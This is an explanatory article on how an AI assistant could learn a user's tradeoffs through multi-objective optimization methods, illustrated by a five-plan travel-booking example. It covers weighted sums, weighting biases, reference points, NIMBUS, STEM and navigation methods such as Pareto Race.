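# Learning what AI users want by letting them steer across tradeoffs

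## Competing objectives and the trouble with asking for weights

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book a trip that is "cheap but not too slow". These aims usually conflict, because faster trips tend to cost more. Any booking trades money for time at some rate, but the user hasn't said what rate they want.

Problems of this kind belong to multi-objective optimization, a branch of operations research, which applies mathematics to planning and decisions. Since the 1970s, researchers have built methods in which a computer finds an attainable result, a person asks for a change, and the computer finds another. An assistant that has to work out what its user wants may be able to borrow this process. A more obvious approach is to ask the user how much each aim matters and compute a result from the answers. The problems with that approach help explain why researchers developed the slower methods.

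### Five plans and a frontier

Suppose the assistant finds five plans for the trip.

| Plan | Cost | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| A | €180 | 11 h |
| B | €220 | 8 h |
| C | €310 | 6.5 h |
| D | €340 | 5 h |
| E | €520 | 4 h |

An objective is a quantity that the person wants higher or lower. Here the objectives are cost and travel time, and the traveller wants both lower. One plan dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Plan B would dominate a sixth plan at €330 and 8.5 hours, so the assistant could drop that plan without asking anybody. Going down the table, each plan costs more and takes less time than the one above it, so none of the five dominates another. All five are Pareto optimal, which means that switching from any of them to a plan that is better on one objective means doing worse on the other. The set of their results, five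 points on a chart of cost against time, is the Pareto frontier.

Two reference points help in reading a frontier. The ideal point combines the best value of each objective on the frontier, here €180 and 4 hours, though no plan offers both. The nadir point combines the worst values on the frontier, €520 and 11 hours. Dominated plans are excluded, so one costing €700 would not change the nadir point.

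Dominance cannot narrow the assistant's options any further. Sinha and Wallenius (2022) explain in *MCDM, EMO and Hybrid Approaches* that nobody can rank solutions that do not dominate one another without information about preferences. That information has to come from the decision maker, the person whose preferences settle the choice. With an AI assistant, this is the user. Theorists often represent the preferences by a value function, which gives higher scores to preferred results. An assistant that had the user's value function could score the five plans and book the one with the highest score, but the function is difficult to obtain.

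### What a price per hour can and cannot select

The usual shortcut is to assume that the value function has a very simple form: multiply each objective by a number, its weight, and add up. Dhurkari (2022), in *MCDM Methods*, describes this as the most widely used way of combining criteria. It is also the simplest scalarization, meaning a formula that turns several objectives into one so that an ordinary solver can return a solution. For the trip, the assistant would look for the plan with the lowest value of

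(cost weight × cost) + (time weight × time).

Only the ratio of the weights affects which plan is best. Dividing everything by the cost weight leaves cost + *p* × time, where *p* is the time weight divided by the cost weight, in euros per hour. This *p* is a tradeoff rate, which is how much of one objective a person would give up for one unit of another. Here it is the most the user would pay to save an hour. The totals below, in euros, show how the plans compare as *p* rises.

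| Plan | €10 an hour | €30 an hour | €60 an hour | €200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **290** | 510 | 840 | 2,380 |
| B | 300 | **460** | 700 | 1,820 |
| C | 375 | 505 | 700 | 1,610 |
| D | 390 | 490 | **640** | 1,340 |
| E | 560 | 640 | 760 | **1,320** |

Comparing pairs of plans gives the exact switching prices. B costs €40 more than A and saves 3 hours, so it is worth the extra money once an hour is worth more than 40 ÷ 3, or €13.33. D costs €120 more than B and also saves 3 hours, so the switching price is €40 an hour. E costs €180 more than D and saves 1 hour, so the switching price is €180. A is therefore best when an hour is worth less than €13.33, B from there to €40, D from €40 to €180, and E above that.

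C never wins, because no value of an hour lets it beat both B and D. C costs €90 more than B and saves 1.5 hours, so it beats B only if an hour is worth more than €60. It costs €30 less than D and takes 1.5 hours longer, so it beats D only if an hour is worth less than €20. On the chart, a straight line from B to D passes through €280 at 6.5 hours. C takes the same time but costs €310, so it lies €30 beyond the line, on the side away from the ideal point. Minimizing a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler toward the frontier from the side of the ideal point and stopping at the first plan it touches. Tilting the ruler can change which plan it touches first, but that plan is never C, because C sits in a dent in the frontier.

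It would be a minor flaw if nobody sensible wanted C. But take a traveller who has to arrive within seven hours and otherwise wants to spend as little as possible. C is the cheapest plan that qualifies, and "seven hours at most" is a perfectly ordinary thing to want. It just isn't a constant price per hour, and a constant price is all that a weighted sum can express. (Methods that start from a list of wished-for values, called a reference point, can reach C.)

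*What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) describes further practical problems with merging objectives into one score. Adding or removing an objective means reworking the formula, and a user who sees only the score can't compare plans in euros and hours.

### What people mean when they give a weight

Even if we leave C aside and assume the user has a constant price per hour, the assistant still has to find out what that price is. The natural question is how much cost and time each matter to the user.

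Weighting price and travel time "equally" gives different results depending on the units. If the program uses the raw figures with travel time in hours, an hour is worth €1 and A wins. If it stores travel time in minutes, a minute is worth €1, so an hour is worth €60 and D wins.

The standard fix is to rescale each objective so that it runs from 0 at the best value on the list to 1 at the worst. Equal weights then make the whole €340 spread in cost count as much as the whole 7-hour spread in time, which values an hour at €48.57, and plan D wins. If plan E sells out, the highest remaining cost is €340 and the shortest remaining time is 5 hours, so the spreads shrink to €160 and 6 hours. Equal weights now value an hour at €26.67, and B wins. Losing E changed the booking even though E would not have been booked in either case. To keep an hour at €48.57, the user would have had to change the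 weights to roughly 0.65 for time and 0.35 for cost. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* notes the same problem in a class of methods common in environmental decisions, where the ranking of options varies with the choice of scoring scales even when the weights stay the same.

A weight on rescaled objectives has meaning only in relation to a range. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, defines it as the relative importance of going from the worst level of an attribute (a measured feature, such as price) to the best. In everyday talk, people call things important without specifying a range. Pöyhönen imagines a job seeker who calls salary the most important goal, yet would turn down a job that paid 10 Finnish marks more but was otherwise worse. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria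 decision analysis*, call direct questions about importance meaningless and say they refuse to answer them.

Most people answer these questions, and experimenters have tested whether the weights they give change with the range of each attribute, as they should. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking in two experiments. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes one of the designs, in which people weighed a job's salary against its vacation days. Salary ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, and vacation ranged either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25. Doubling the vacation range should roughly double the weight of vacation relative to salary. When people simply assigned weights, the relative weight of vacation did not rise at all.

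People adjusted their weights to the range more when asked in two other ways. In swing weighting, they compare whole changes, such as ten more days off against $10,000 more pay. In tradeoff weighting, they vary one value until two changes seem equally good. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, scores the results on an index where 0 means no adjustment to the range and 1 means the full adjustment that theory requires. Fischer's direct weights scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62 and tradeoff weights between 0.63 and 0.78. An earlier experiment, *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found too little adjustment with both methods it tested, and Monat gives its average score as 0.34.

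How much harm this does depends on the list of options. Monat constructs a bad case with three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and splits the rest evenly among fuel economy, performance and style. Rescaling stretches the $200 price gap over the whole scale, so the cheapest car wins easily, although it is worst, or tied for worst, on everything else. Partial adjustment is not enough to change this. With the weights Monat works out for an index of 0.62, about what swing weighting achieved, the cheapest car still beats the most expensive one by 5.07 points to 4.94. Full adjustment reverses the order by a wide margin.

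Monat concludes that the scales are at fault and would leave people's sense of importance alone. A buyer would set the end points once, from experience or aspiration, and keep them whatever is on sale. In the trip example, losing E would then change nothing. But the user must now say which cost gets a zero and which a full score, and the implied price of an hour depends on the answer.

An alternative to asking for weights is to ask how much money an hour is worth. Baron tried something close to this with 53 people, nearly all students, in an online questionnaire about buying a CD player or a television. Participants said how much more they would pay to buy from a nearer shop, or how much longer they would travel for a lower price. The average implied value of an hour ranged from $15.68 to $76.02 depending on the question. Much of the spread came from the price of the item. Tripling the price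 while keeping the travel times the same nearly doubled the value of an hour, from $15.68 to $29.44 in one pair of questions and from $39.56 to $76.02 in another. People seem to judge a saving as a share of the price, even though an hour of travel is the same hour whatever they are buying. If these figures were in euros, an assistant using the lowest would book plan B, and one using the highest would book plan D.

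Answers to tradeoff questions can also depend on which attribute serves as the yardstick for balancing the others. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) tested 336 people choosing an apartment and found that the resulting weights differed according to whether the yardstick was the most or the least important attribute. Using both yardsticks reduced the distortion.

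### Splitting an objective into parts

The level of detail in the list matters as well as the ranges. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the same three objectives, spelled out as three, four, five or six attributes. Under several weighting techniques, people gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The effect was somewhat smaller when weights were derived from judgments of whole options than when people were asked about each attribute separately.

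An assistant could fall into this without noticing. A user who tends to spread weight evenly would give fare and travel time one half each if a form listed only those two, but would give time two thirds in total if the form split it into hours on board and hours spent waiting. With plan E sold out, that change raises the implied value of an hour of travel time from €26.67 to €53.33, so the form designer's decision to split travel time moves the booking from B to D.

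Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, found five experiments on splitting, all of which reported the effect. Warning people about the bias does not reliably remove it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried instruction and training with local residents and university students in a real case, the regulation of a lake and river system. The bias appeared even among people who had been told to avoid it, and some students treated the task as a calculation exercise.

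Most of this evidence comes from students making hypothetical choices, so it calls for some caution. Marttunen and colleagues therefore examined the weights in 61 published environmental and energy decisions. Nearly all of these had used a different procedure, in which people first weight the broad headings and then divide each heading's weight among its parts. This procedure introduces its own distortion, because an objective tends to get less weight when its heading contains many objectives than when it contains few. The real cases mostly agreed with the laboratory findings, except that Marttunen and colleagues found no sign that people simply give every objective the same weight, so the user described above, who spreads weight evenly, is a simplification.

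### The case for weights anyway

Stated weights still have advantages. A user can give two numbers in seconds. Another person can later read the numbers, object to them and rerun the calculation, which matters more as the stakes rise, as in the analysis of disposal options for the United Kingdom's radioactive waste that Morton and Fasolo cite. They expect demand for transparent methods to grow. Weights can also be reused if the assistant stores them as a price. Once it has recorded that its user will pay up to €50 to save an hour, it can apply that price to next month's trip without asking again, whereas a pair of weights may be tied to this month's list of options.

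Asking for weights should also be compared with what people do unaided. According to Morton and Fasolo, they often use simple rules that avoid tradeoffs, such as choosing the option that is best on the most important criterion. A wrong weight also often does no harm. Plan D is best at any price between €40 and €180, so a user could misstate the price by a factor of four and still get the right plan. Monat accepts that poor adjustment often leaves an analysis's conclusion unchanged.

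People can also reduce some of these errors by revising their answers. In another of Baron's experiments, 63 people compared the side effects of medical treatments by giving three ratios, one of which had to equal the product of the other two. When the answers were inconsistent, buttons showed which way each one could move, and people chose which to adjust until all three agreed. In one check, a ratio that should have been 0.5 was on average 0.026 too high at first and 0.005 too high afterwards. The initial error was small, and consistent answers can still be wrong. But participants made larger corrections when the required direction reduced the known bias than when it increased it, which suggests that they used some judgment and didn't just follow the buttons. Pöyhönen likewise recommends that people see and evaluate results while they are still giving weights.

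### Before the search, after it, or during it

In all the methods above, the user states preferences before the search, and the program optimizes once and returns a single plan. Sinha and Wallenius call this approach highly error-prone, because a small mistake at the start can lead to an entirely different solution and the user has not seen what is available. Osika and colleagues cite psychological research in which people often form their preferences as they choose, from the options in front of them. If so, the assistant is asking for some preferences that the user has not formed yet.

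The assistant could compute the whole frontier and let the user choose afterwards. This is plainly the best approach for this trip, because all five rows, including C, fit on a phone screen. It works less well for larger problems. Osika and colleagues note that five objectives can produce hundreds of solutions, and that even three or four can make the tradeoffs overwhelming. With more than three, a simple chart can no longer show the solutions. Finding them all also takes a lot of computation, when the user wants only one.

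The user steers during the search by reacting to a result, which the program uses to find another, and this repeats until the user accepts one. Suppose the assistant first offers B. The user replies that eight hours is too long and that about €300 would be all right. The assistant offers C, at €310, and mentions that €30 more would save another hour and a half. The user takes D. No one stated a weight, and the user made the last choice by considering a specific tradeoff, €30 for 1.5 hours, instead of the importance of time in general.

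Sinha and Wallenius find these methods appealing partly because users can learn their own preferences along the way. In some of these methods, the user can change course midway and the search adapts. Like the people in Baron's questionnaire, however, a user who steers may still compare that €30 with the fare instead of with the hour and a half. But steering means the user no longer has to settle the rate in advance, for plans they have never seen.

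## How a wish becomes a new solution

When the user rejected B as too slow and said about €300 would be all right, the assistant offered C. To do this, a program has to turn the user's remark into a formula that is lowest for a plan the user may like better.

Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev (2016), in *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, describe the loop that methods of this kind share. The program computes the ideal and nadir points, so that the user knows what range of values to expect, and shows a Pareto optimal solution to start from. The user reacts, and the program builds a scalarization from the reaction, solves it and shows the result, sometimes with a few alternatives to choose from. This repeats until the user is happy with a solution, the user gets tired, or the program meets a stopping rule. In the last case, the program should check that the user agrees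 to stop.

The methods differ mainly in the kind of feedback they accept. Users can name the values they want for the objectives, sort the objectives into those that should improve and those that may get worse, state or judge a tradeoff between objectives, or pick a favourite from several solutions.

### Wishing for values

A list of numbers is the simplest reaction to turn into a formula. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, argued for it using the example of shopping. Shoppers know they need milk, bread and a shirt for a child, and they might add a toy if there is money left. They don't rank bundles of goods by total value. Wierzbicki concluded that a program should ask users for aspiration levels, meaning a wished-for value for each objective, instead of weights. These values form a reference point, which may or may not be attainable.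 After each round, the program shows the wish next to the best result it could find, and the user either accepts the result or changes the wish.

Suppose the user wishes for €300 and 7 hours. For each plan, the program calculates how far the plan falls short of the wish on each objective. A negative shortfall means the plan beats the wish on that objective. To make the two shortfalls comparable, the program divides each by its objective's range on the frontier, which is €340 for cost and 7 hours for time.

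| Plan | Cost | Travel time | Cost shortfall | Time shortfall | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €180 | 11 h | −0.353 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| B | €220 | 8 h | −0.235 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| C | €310 | 6.5 h | 0.029 | −0.071 | **0.029** |
| D | €340 | 5 h | 0.118 | −0.286 | 0.118 |
| E | €520 | 4 h | 0.647 | −0.429 | 0.647 |

The program returns the plan whose larger shortfall is smallest. That is plan C, which is €10 over budget and half an hour under the target time.

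The full formula, the achievement scalarizing function, has one more term. In the version that Miettinen and colleagues give, the program minimizes

max [*wᵢ* (*fᵢ*(*x*) − *zᵢ*)] + *ρ* × sum of [*wᵢ* (*fᵢ*(*x*) − *zᵢ*)]

where *fᵢ*(*x*) is the value of objective *i* for solution *x*, *zᵢ* is the wish for that objective, *wᵢ* is a fixed scaling factor (here, one divided by the range) and *ρ* is a small positive number.

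The sum term breaks ties. A sixth plan at €310 and 7 hours would be dominated by C, which costs the same and is faster. Yet both plans have a largest shortfall of 0.029, because both miss the budget by €10. The shortfalls add up to −0.042 for C and 0.029 for the sixth plan, so adding even a hundredth of the sum ranks C ahead. Without the term, the program might return a plan that the user could improve on without giving anything up.

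### Why C is now within reach

No price per hour makes a weighted sum select C. The achievement function can select it if the reference point is exactly on C, at €310 and 6.5 hours, because both of C's shortfalls are then zero. Since C is Pareto optimal, every other plan on the frontier is worse on at least one objective, so its largest shortfall is above zero and the function selects C. The same argument works for any Pareto optimal solution on a frontier of any shape. Geometrically, using a weighted sum is like sliding a straight ruler toward the frontier, which can't reach a plan inside a dent, while using the largest shortfall is like sliding a right-angled corner, which can.

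The sum term weakens this guarantee slightly, because it is a weighted sum and opens the corner a little. With the reference point on C, plan D overtakes C once *ρ* is above 0.7. Wierzbicki (1998) gives the general limit in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*. The formula can reach a solution as long as no switch away from it gains more than 1 + 1/*ρ* times what it gives up, in scaled units. Switching from C to D gives up 0.088 of the cost range and gains 0.214 of the time range, which is 2.43 times as much, and 1 + 1/0.7 is also 2.43. With *ρ* at 0.01, the limit is 101, far above the ratio for any switch on this list. On a smooth frontier, the formula may still miss a few extreme solutions where a tiny sacrifice on one objective would bring an enormous gain on another, but Wierzbicki points out that decision makers rarely insist on those.

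The formula also works when a wish is too modest. An older technique, goal programming, looks for the result closest to the goal. The assistant earlier dropped the plan at €330 and 8.5 hours because B dominates it. If that plan were still on the list and the user wished for exactly those figures, goal programming would return it, because its distance from the goal is zero. The achievement function would return B, which is €110 cheaper and half an hour faster, because the program keeps reducing a shortfall even below zero. Wierzbicki calls this "coming close or better" and compares the program to an ideal staff, who keep improving the plan after meeting the boss's target, when real staff might stop.

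If the winning score is clearly above zero, no plan satisfies the whole wish, and the assistant can tell the user so. If it is below zero, the user could have asked for more.

Wierzbicki's procedure gives the user several results per round. After finding the first result, the program relaxes the wish on one objective at a time, by the distance between the wish and that result, and solves again each time. Suppose the user first asks for €180 and 4 hours, which is impossible. The first result is C, and the two relaxed wishes give D and B, so the user sees a good part of the frontier. With the more realistic wish of €300 and 7 hours, the relaxation is small and both extra results are C again. So the closer the wish is to the frontier, the narrower and more detailed the survey.

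The user doesn't need a fixed value function for this, or to be consistent from one wish to the next. Kallio, Lewandowski and Orchard-Hays (1980), in *An Implementation of the Reference Point Approach for Multiobjective Optimization*, describe the aim as a sequence of efficient solutions that interest the decision maker, which need not lead to the optimum of any utility function. The drawback is that users get little help in choosing the next wish. They also need to feel that their changes have a sensible effect. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki (1988), in *Aspiration Based Decision Analysis and Support Part I*, want small changes in the wish to produce small changes in the result, since users may otherwise get frustrated trying to reach an outcome that the system can produce in theory. This is a reasonable demand on a smooth frontier, but with only five plans the result has to jump.

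### Sorting the objectives

A user looking at plan D may find it easier to say what is wrong with it than to state a complete wish. In NIMBUS, a method Miettinen and Mäkelä first published in 1995, the user does this by sorting the objectives into up to five classes.

| What the user wants for an objective | What the program does with it |
|---|---|
| Improve it as far as possible | Minimizes its distance from the ideal value and never lets it get worse than now |
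| Improve it to a target | Minimizes its distance from the target and never lets it get worse than now |
| Keep it as it is | Never lets it get worse than now |
| Let it get worse, up to a bound | Enforces the bound |
| Let it change freely | Sets no limit |

At least one objective has to go into the first two classes and at least one into the last two, because on the frontier one objective can improve only if another gets worse. For a longer trip, a user might ask for lower emissions, a fare near €300 and no additional changes of train, accept up to seven hours of travel, and leave the departure time open.

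The program then minimizes

max [(*fᵢ*(*x*) − ideal value) ÷ range, (*fⱼ*(*x*) − target) ÷ range] + *ρ* × sum of [*f*(*x*) ÷ range]

subject to the limits in the table. The index *i* runs over the objectives to improve as far as possible, *j* runs over those with a target, and the small sum covers all objectives. (Strictly, the range runs from the nadir point to a point slightly better than the ideal.)

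Suppose the user is at D, which costs €340 and takes 5 hours, and asks to lower the cost toward €300 while letting travel time rise to at most 7 hours. A and B take too long and E costs more than D, so only C and D satisfy the limits. The program returns C, at €310, because its cost is above the target by only 0.029 of the cost range, compared with 0.118 for D.

The program returns a plan even though none costs €300 or less and takes 7 hours or less. It gets as close as it can to the €300 target without exceeding the 7-hour limit. The current plan always satisfies the limits, so there is always a plan to return. If the user had allowed only 6 hours, the program would have returned D again, and the user would have learned that one extra hour is not enough to lower the price.

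The program can also derive a reference point from the same sorting. For each objective, it uses the user's target or bound if there is one. Otherwise it uses the current value for an objective to keep, the ideal value for one to improve as far as possible, and the nadir value for one that may change freely. Here the reference point is €300 and 7 hours, the same as the wish in the earlier example.

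Developers have published several formulas for reference points, and they can return different solutions for the same wish. The satisficing trade-off method, for instance, divides each objective's distance from the ideal by the distance between the wish and the ideal. For a wish of €300 and 7 hours, it returns C, as the achievement function does. But for €200 and 9 hours it returns A, whereas the achievement function returns B. This wish is only €20 above the lowest fare, so the trade-off method gives each extra euro a large weight. The user's two figures aren't enough to determine which result fits their wish better. *Synchronous approach in interactive multiobjective optimization* (2006) addresses this problem with a version of NIMBUS that runs several formulas on the same preferences. The user can ask for up to four results per round and choose among them. They can also ask for solutions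 between any two results and return to earlier ones, so a badly judged classification does little harm.

STEM (step method), which dates from 1971, requires less input from the user. The program first finds the solution closest to the ideal point by weighted distance, using weights calculated from the ideal and nadir values. This solution is C under one of the published weight formulas. The user then says which objectives are already good enough and how much worse each of those may become. The program sets the weights of these objectives to zero, adds the user's limits, and brings the remaining objectives as close to their ideal values as it can without letting any of them get worse.

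If the user finds C too expensive and would accept 8 hours, the program returns B, for €220. If the user offers only 7.5 hours, the program returns C again. Miettinen and colleagues see choosing the concession as the hard part of STEM, since users have to guess how much to concede to get the improvement they want, and they can't specify the improvement itself. The process stops when the user is satisfied with everything. It also stops when the user is satisfied with nothing, because then there is nothing to concede. Like the reference point method and NIMBUS, STEM makes no assumption about a value function.

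### Stating a rate, judging an offer, picking a favourite

Even with their value function written down, a traveller would not know which wish to type into the reference point method or how much to concede in STEM. In other methods, the user answers questions that could be answered from a value function. This makes those methods easier to test with a simulated decision maker, but also more reliant on the user's preferences being stable.

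Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg published one of these in 1972 and applied it to running a university department. The user states tradeoff rates only for solutions near the current one. The method needs a smooth problem, so this example assumes that a carrier sells every travel time between 4 and 11 hours, at a fare that rises smoothly as the trip gets shorter. At 8 hours, the user says that saving another hour would be worth €60. If the fare there rises by only €20 per hour saved, a faster trip is a good deal. The program shows several faster, more expensive trips, the user picks one, and the program asks for the rate again at the new solution. The search ends where the user's rate matches the rate at which the fare rises.

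With more objectives, the program uses the stated rates to estimate the slope of the value function, then finds the attainable direction in which estimated value rises most. This works only under strong assumptions. The user must have a value function and know it implicitly, the function must be smooth and concave (roughly, each further gain adds less value than the last), and the set of feasible decisions must be convex, meaning any mixture of two feasible decisions is also feasible. If the value function were a weighted sum of the objectives, the rates would be the same everywhere and one round would be enough.

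Miettinen and colleagues find the theory convincing but have doubts about using it in practice. With five objectives, the user has to state four rates correctly and consistently in every round. In Baron's questionnaire, the value people placed on an hour changed with the price of the item, which gives some reason to share these doubts.

In a 1976 paper, Zionts and Wallenius described a method that doesn't require the user to produce numbers. The program offers an exchange, and the user says yes or no. For the trip, it might start with a price of €10 an hour, which gives plan A, and offer to save 3 hours for €40 more. If the user says yes, an hour must be worth more than €13.33 to them. The program then tries a price that fits this answer, say €25, which gives plan B, and offers to save 3 more hours for €120. If the user says yes again, an hour must be worth more than €40, so the program tries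 €60, which gives plan D. The user then declines to pay €180 to save one more hour, and the search stops at D. From these answers, the program has worked out that an hour is worth between €40 and €180 to the user.

In its basic form, this method assumes that the user's value function is a weighted sum, so it could never offer C. Zionts and Wallenius designed it for problems without dents in the frontier, where this limitation matters less, but a designer working with a short list of flights should know about it. Even when every question in an interface is concrete and sensible, the underlying method can still use a weighted sum and miss options like C.

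In the procedure that Steuer and Choo published in 1983, the user only has to choose among solutions. The program draws many sets of weights and, for each set, finds the solution whose largest weighted distance from the ideal point is smallest. Like the achievement function, this rule selects with a corner, so it can reach C. The program then shows a few clearly different solutions, and the user picks a favourite. In the next round, the program draws weights only from a smaller region around those that produced the favourite.

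On the trip list, cost weights of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 (with the rest on time) produce E, C and A. If the user picks C, the program might continue with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which produce D, C and B. The full procedure solves twice as many problems as it shows results, to avoid near duplicates. This can be slow when each solution takes long to compute. The procedure assumes nothing about the shape of the value function, but it relies on the user choosing consistently. The program cannot return to a region of weights it has discarded, so a user who picks E in the first round and regrets it later may have to start again.

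### Where the weights went

Nearly all of these methods use weights internally, although they are meant to spare people from stating them. Zionts and Wallenius's program deduces the weights from people's answers, Steuer and Choo's draws them at random, and STEM's calculates them. In the reference point method, the scaling factors act as weights. Dividing cost by €340 and time by 7 hours makes one hour too many count as much as €48.57 too much, the same price per hour that equal weights implied in the weighted sum.

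The achievement function's choice depends less on that number than the weighted sum's does. In the weighted sum, losing E lowered the number to €26.67 and changed the booking. With a wish of €300 and 7 hours, the achievement function returns C at both prices. It returns C whenever the scaling counts an hour over the wish as worse than €10 over it, because B misses the wish by an hour and C misses it by €10.

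Scaling can still cause trouble. If a programmer forgets to rescale and uses raw euros and hours, an hour too many counts the same as €1 too much, and the program returns B. Wierzbicki conceded in 1979 that somebody has to choose reasonable scales, but denied that this amounts to choosing the tradeoffs. That seems right as long as the scales are reasonable. They are less certain to be reasonable in a large nonlinear problem than in a table of five plans, because the ranges depend on the nadir point, which the program can usually only estimate.

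A user can also recover from poor scaling, at least in principle. *Equivalent reference points in Multiobjective Programming* (Luque, Lopez-Agudo and Marcenaro-Gutierrez, 2014) restates the known result that, with the scaling factors fixed, changing the reference point is enough to reach any Pareto optimal solution, apart from the small exception that comes with the sum term. A weighted sum with fixed weights, by contrast, gives only one answer. But a bad scale makes the solution less responsive to changes in the wish. With raw units, a user who receives B and asks for €300 and 6.5 hours will receive B again, and has to wish for something very close to C to get C.

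"Without stating weights" therefore describes the user's side of the exchange. The user sees and judges figures such as €310 and 6.5 hours. Someone who has entered weights can also look at the result and revise them, but it is hard to predict what changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.6 will do, whereas asking for a lower fare states the desired change directly.

Developers disagree about whether the program should draw conclusions from the user's reactions. Wierzbicki argued in a 1998 paper that it "should not outguess its user" by building a model of their preferences, and should follow the latest instruction instead. Zionts and Wallenius's program does build a very simple model, and uses it to choose the next question. After a session of wishes, an assistant could remember the user's requests and final choice. After a series of accepted and declined offers, it could also remember a range for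 how much of one goal the user would give up to gain more of another, though that range is only as reliable as the assumption used to infer it.

### Converting one kind of answer into another

People may want to change how they state their preferences partway through. *Equivalent Information for Multiobjective Interactive Procedures*, a 2007 paper by Luque, Caballero, Molina and Ruiz, observes that users who find a method's questions uncomfortable are likely to answer inconsistently, in which case the method misses the solution they would like most. The paper defines two pieces of preference information as equivalent when they lead their respective methods to the same solution.

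*Towards a Unified Global Interactive Multiobjective Decision System* (Cabello, Luque and Ruiz, 2009) describes PROMOIN, a program that uses this definition. It offers twelve interactive methods for linear problems, including STEM, the reference point method and the three from the previous section. When a user switches methods, PROMOIN works out which answers in the new method would have led to the solutions found so far, and shows them as a guide for what to enter next. Cabello and colleagues expect this to help most near the end of a session, when a user is tired of the same question or can't answer it any more precisely. They also present GLIDE, a single formula that a programmer can turn into the scalarization of any of thirteen methods, including NIMBUS and STEM, by changing its parameters.

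Some conversions are short enough to do by hand. Wierzbicki's 1998 paper shows how to turn a reference point into weights for a formula that minimizes the largest weighted distance from the ideal point. Each weight is proportional to the objective's range divided by the distance between the wish and the ideal value. For the wish of €300 and 7 hours, these ratios are 340 ÷ 120 for cost and 7 ÷ 3 for time. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are about 0.55 and 0.45, and the formula returns C. (Wierzbicki in fact describes Steuer and Choo's procedure as one in which the user names aspiration levels and the program converts them, where Miettinen and colleagues describe picking from a sample.)

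The converted weights are valid only for that formula. In a weighted sum of the rescaled objectives, the same weights of 0.55 and 0.45 would value an hour at €40, and B and D would tie for first place with C third. The weights would therefore be misleading if an assistant stored them without the formula.

Conversion can also lose information. A program can always derive a reference point from a NIMBUS classification, but it can't always derive a classification from a reference point. From plan D, a user may wish for €300 and 4.5 hours, which would improve both objectives. No classification can express that wish, because every classification must allow at least one objective to get worse. Converting a classification to a reference point turns the instruction to improve cost as far as possible into €180, which doesn't show whether the user wanted that specific price or the lowest fare available.

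Luque and colleagues prove that the solution stays the same if a user makes every part of the wish stricter or looser by the same share of its range. For example, wishes of €266 and 6.3 hours, €300 and 7 hours, and €334 and 7.7 hours all return C. So a user gains nothing by being uniformly more demanding, and an assistant that sees only the chosen plan cannot tell how demanding the user was.

Two equivalent answers lead to the same solution but can express different preferences. A user who settles on D might value an hour at €50 or at €170. No price per hour would explain a choice of C. PROMOIN avoids this case because it handles only linear problems, whose frontiers have no dents. An assistant choosing from a list of flights would encounter it when a user who had accepted C switched to questions about the price of an hour.

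## Moving continuously along the frontier or toward it

In the methods above, the user reacts to one solution and then gets another, without seeing anything in between. With five plans, a user who goes from plan B to plan D misses only plan C. But if fares rose smoothly as trips got shorter, the user might have preferred a plan somewhere between B and D, and would have learned something from watching the fare rise. Another group of methods shows this movement and lets the user steer and stop it.

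Allmendinger, Ehrgott and colleagues (2015), in *Navigation in Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, call this navigation. They define it as an interactive procedure in which a decision maker moves through a set of points, each a combination of objective values, in search of the Pareto optimal solution they prefer most. The set can be the whole frontier, part of it, or something else, such as an approximation. While exploring, the user has full control and learns about the problem. The program can help, for instance by pointing out that the user keeps returning to the same points. Users who want to be convinced that they have found the best solution can ask for stronger support, which may come from a value function that the program estimated from their earlier choices. Allmendinger and colleagues expect people to be somewhat inconsistent while they explore, and want methods to allow for it.

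*Interactive Nonconvex Pareto Navigator for Multiobjective Optimization* (Hartikainen, Miettinen and Klamroth, 2019) lists the properties that a navigation method should have. Users should be able to reach every Pareto optimal solution from any starting point, and should not have to wait more than a couple of seconds for a new result. They should be able to return to any point they have passed and move in another direction. The controls and the display should demand little mental effort. If users move along an approximation of the frontier, the program should be able to measure and improve the approximation's accuracy. Hartikainen and colleagues want users to end up confident in their choice and able to justify it, and do not aim for a short search.

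The need for a result within seconds has shaped these methods more than anything else, because computing one Pareto optimal solution can take much longer.

### Driving along the frontier

*A pareto race* (Korhonen and Wallenius, 1988) presents Pareto Race, a program that works like a driving game. The screen shows each objective as a number and a bar, and the bars grow and shrink as the user moves along the frontier. The program ran on an IBM PC, and its main example was the disposal of sewage sludge in the sea off New York.

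*Quadratic Pareto Race* (Korhonen and Yu, 1997) describes controls copied from the original. The space bar is the accelerator. One function key shifts up a gear, another shifts up a gear in reverse, and a third is the brake. To turn, the user presses the number of the objective that should improve more, and more presses make the turn sharper. *Navigation Methods in Multiobjective Optimization* (Nieminen, 2024) explains that the user can also keep an objective from getting worse than its current value, and lift that restriction later.

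Behind the controls is the achievement function from the reference point method, with a wish that moves:

wish = starting wish + *t* × reference direction

The reference direction specifies how much the wish changes on each objective as *t* grows. For each value of *t*, the program uses the achievement function to select a solution, so the solution moves along the frontier as the wish changes. A higher gear makes the steps in *t* bigger, and a turn changes the reference direction. The user doesn't have to type in any of these numbers.

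Suppose a company's travel office books hundreds of these trips a year and can split them among the five plans in any proportion. Its objectives are the average cost and the average travel time. Plan C is no longer worth using, because an even split between B and D gives the same average time for €30 less. The frontier now runs in straight lines from A to B, from B to D and from D to E.

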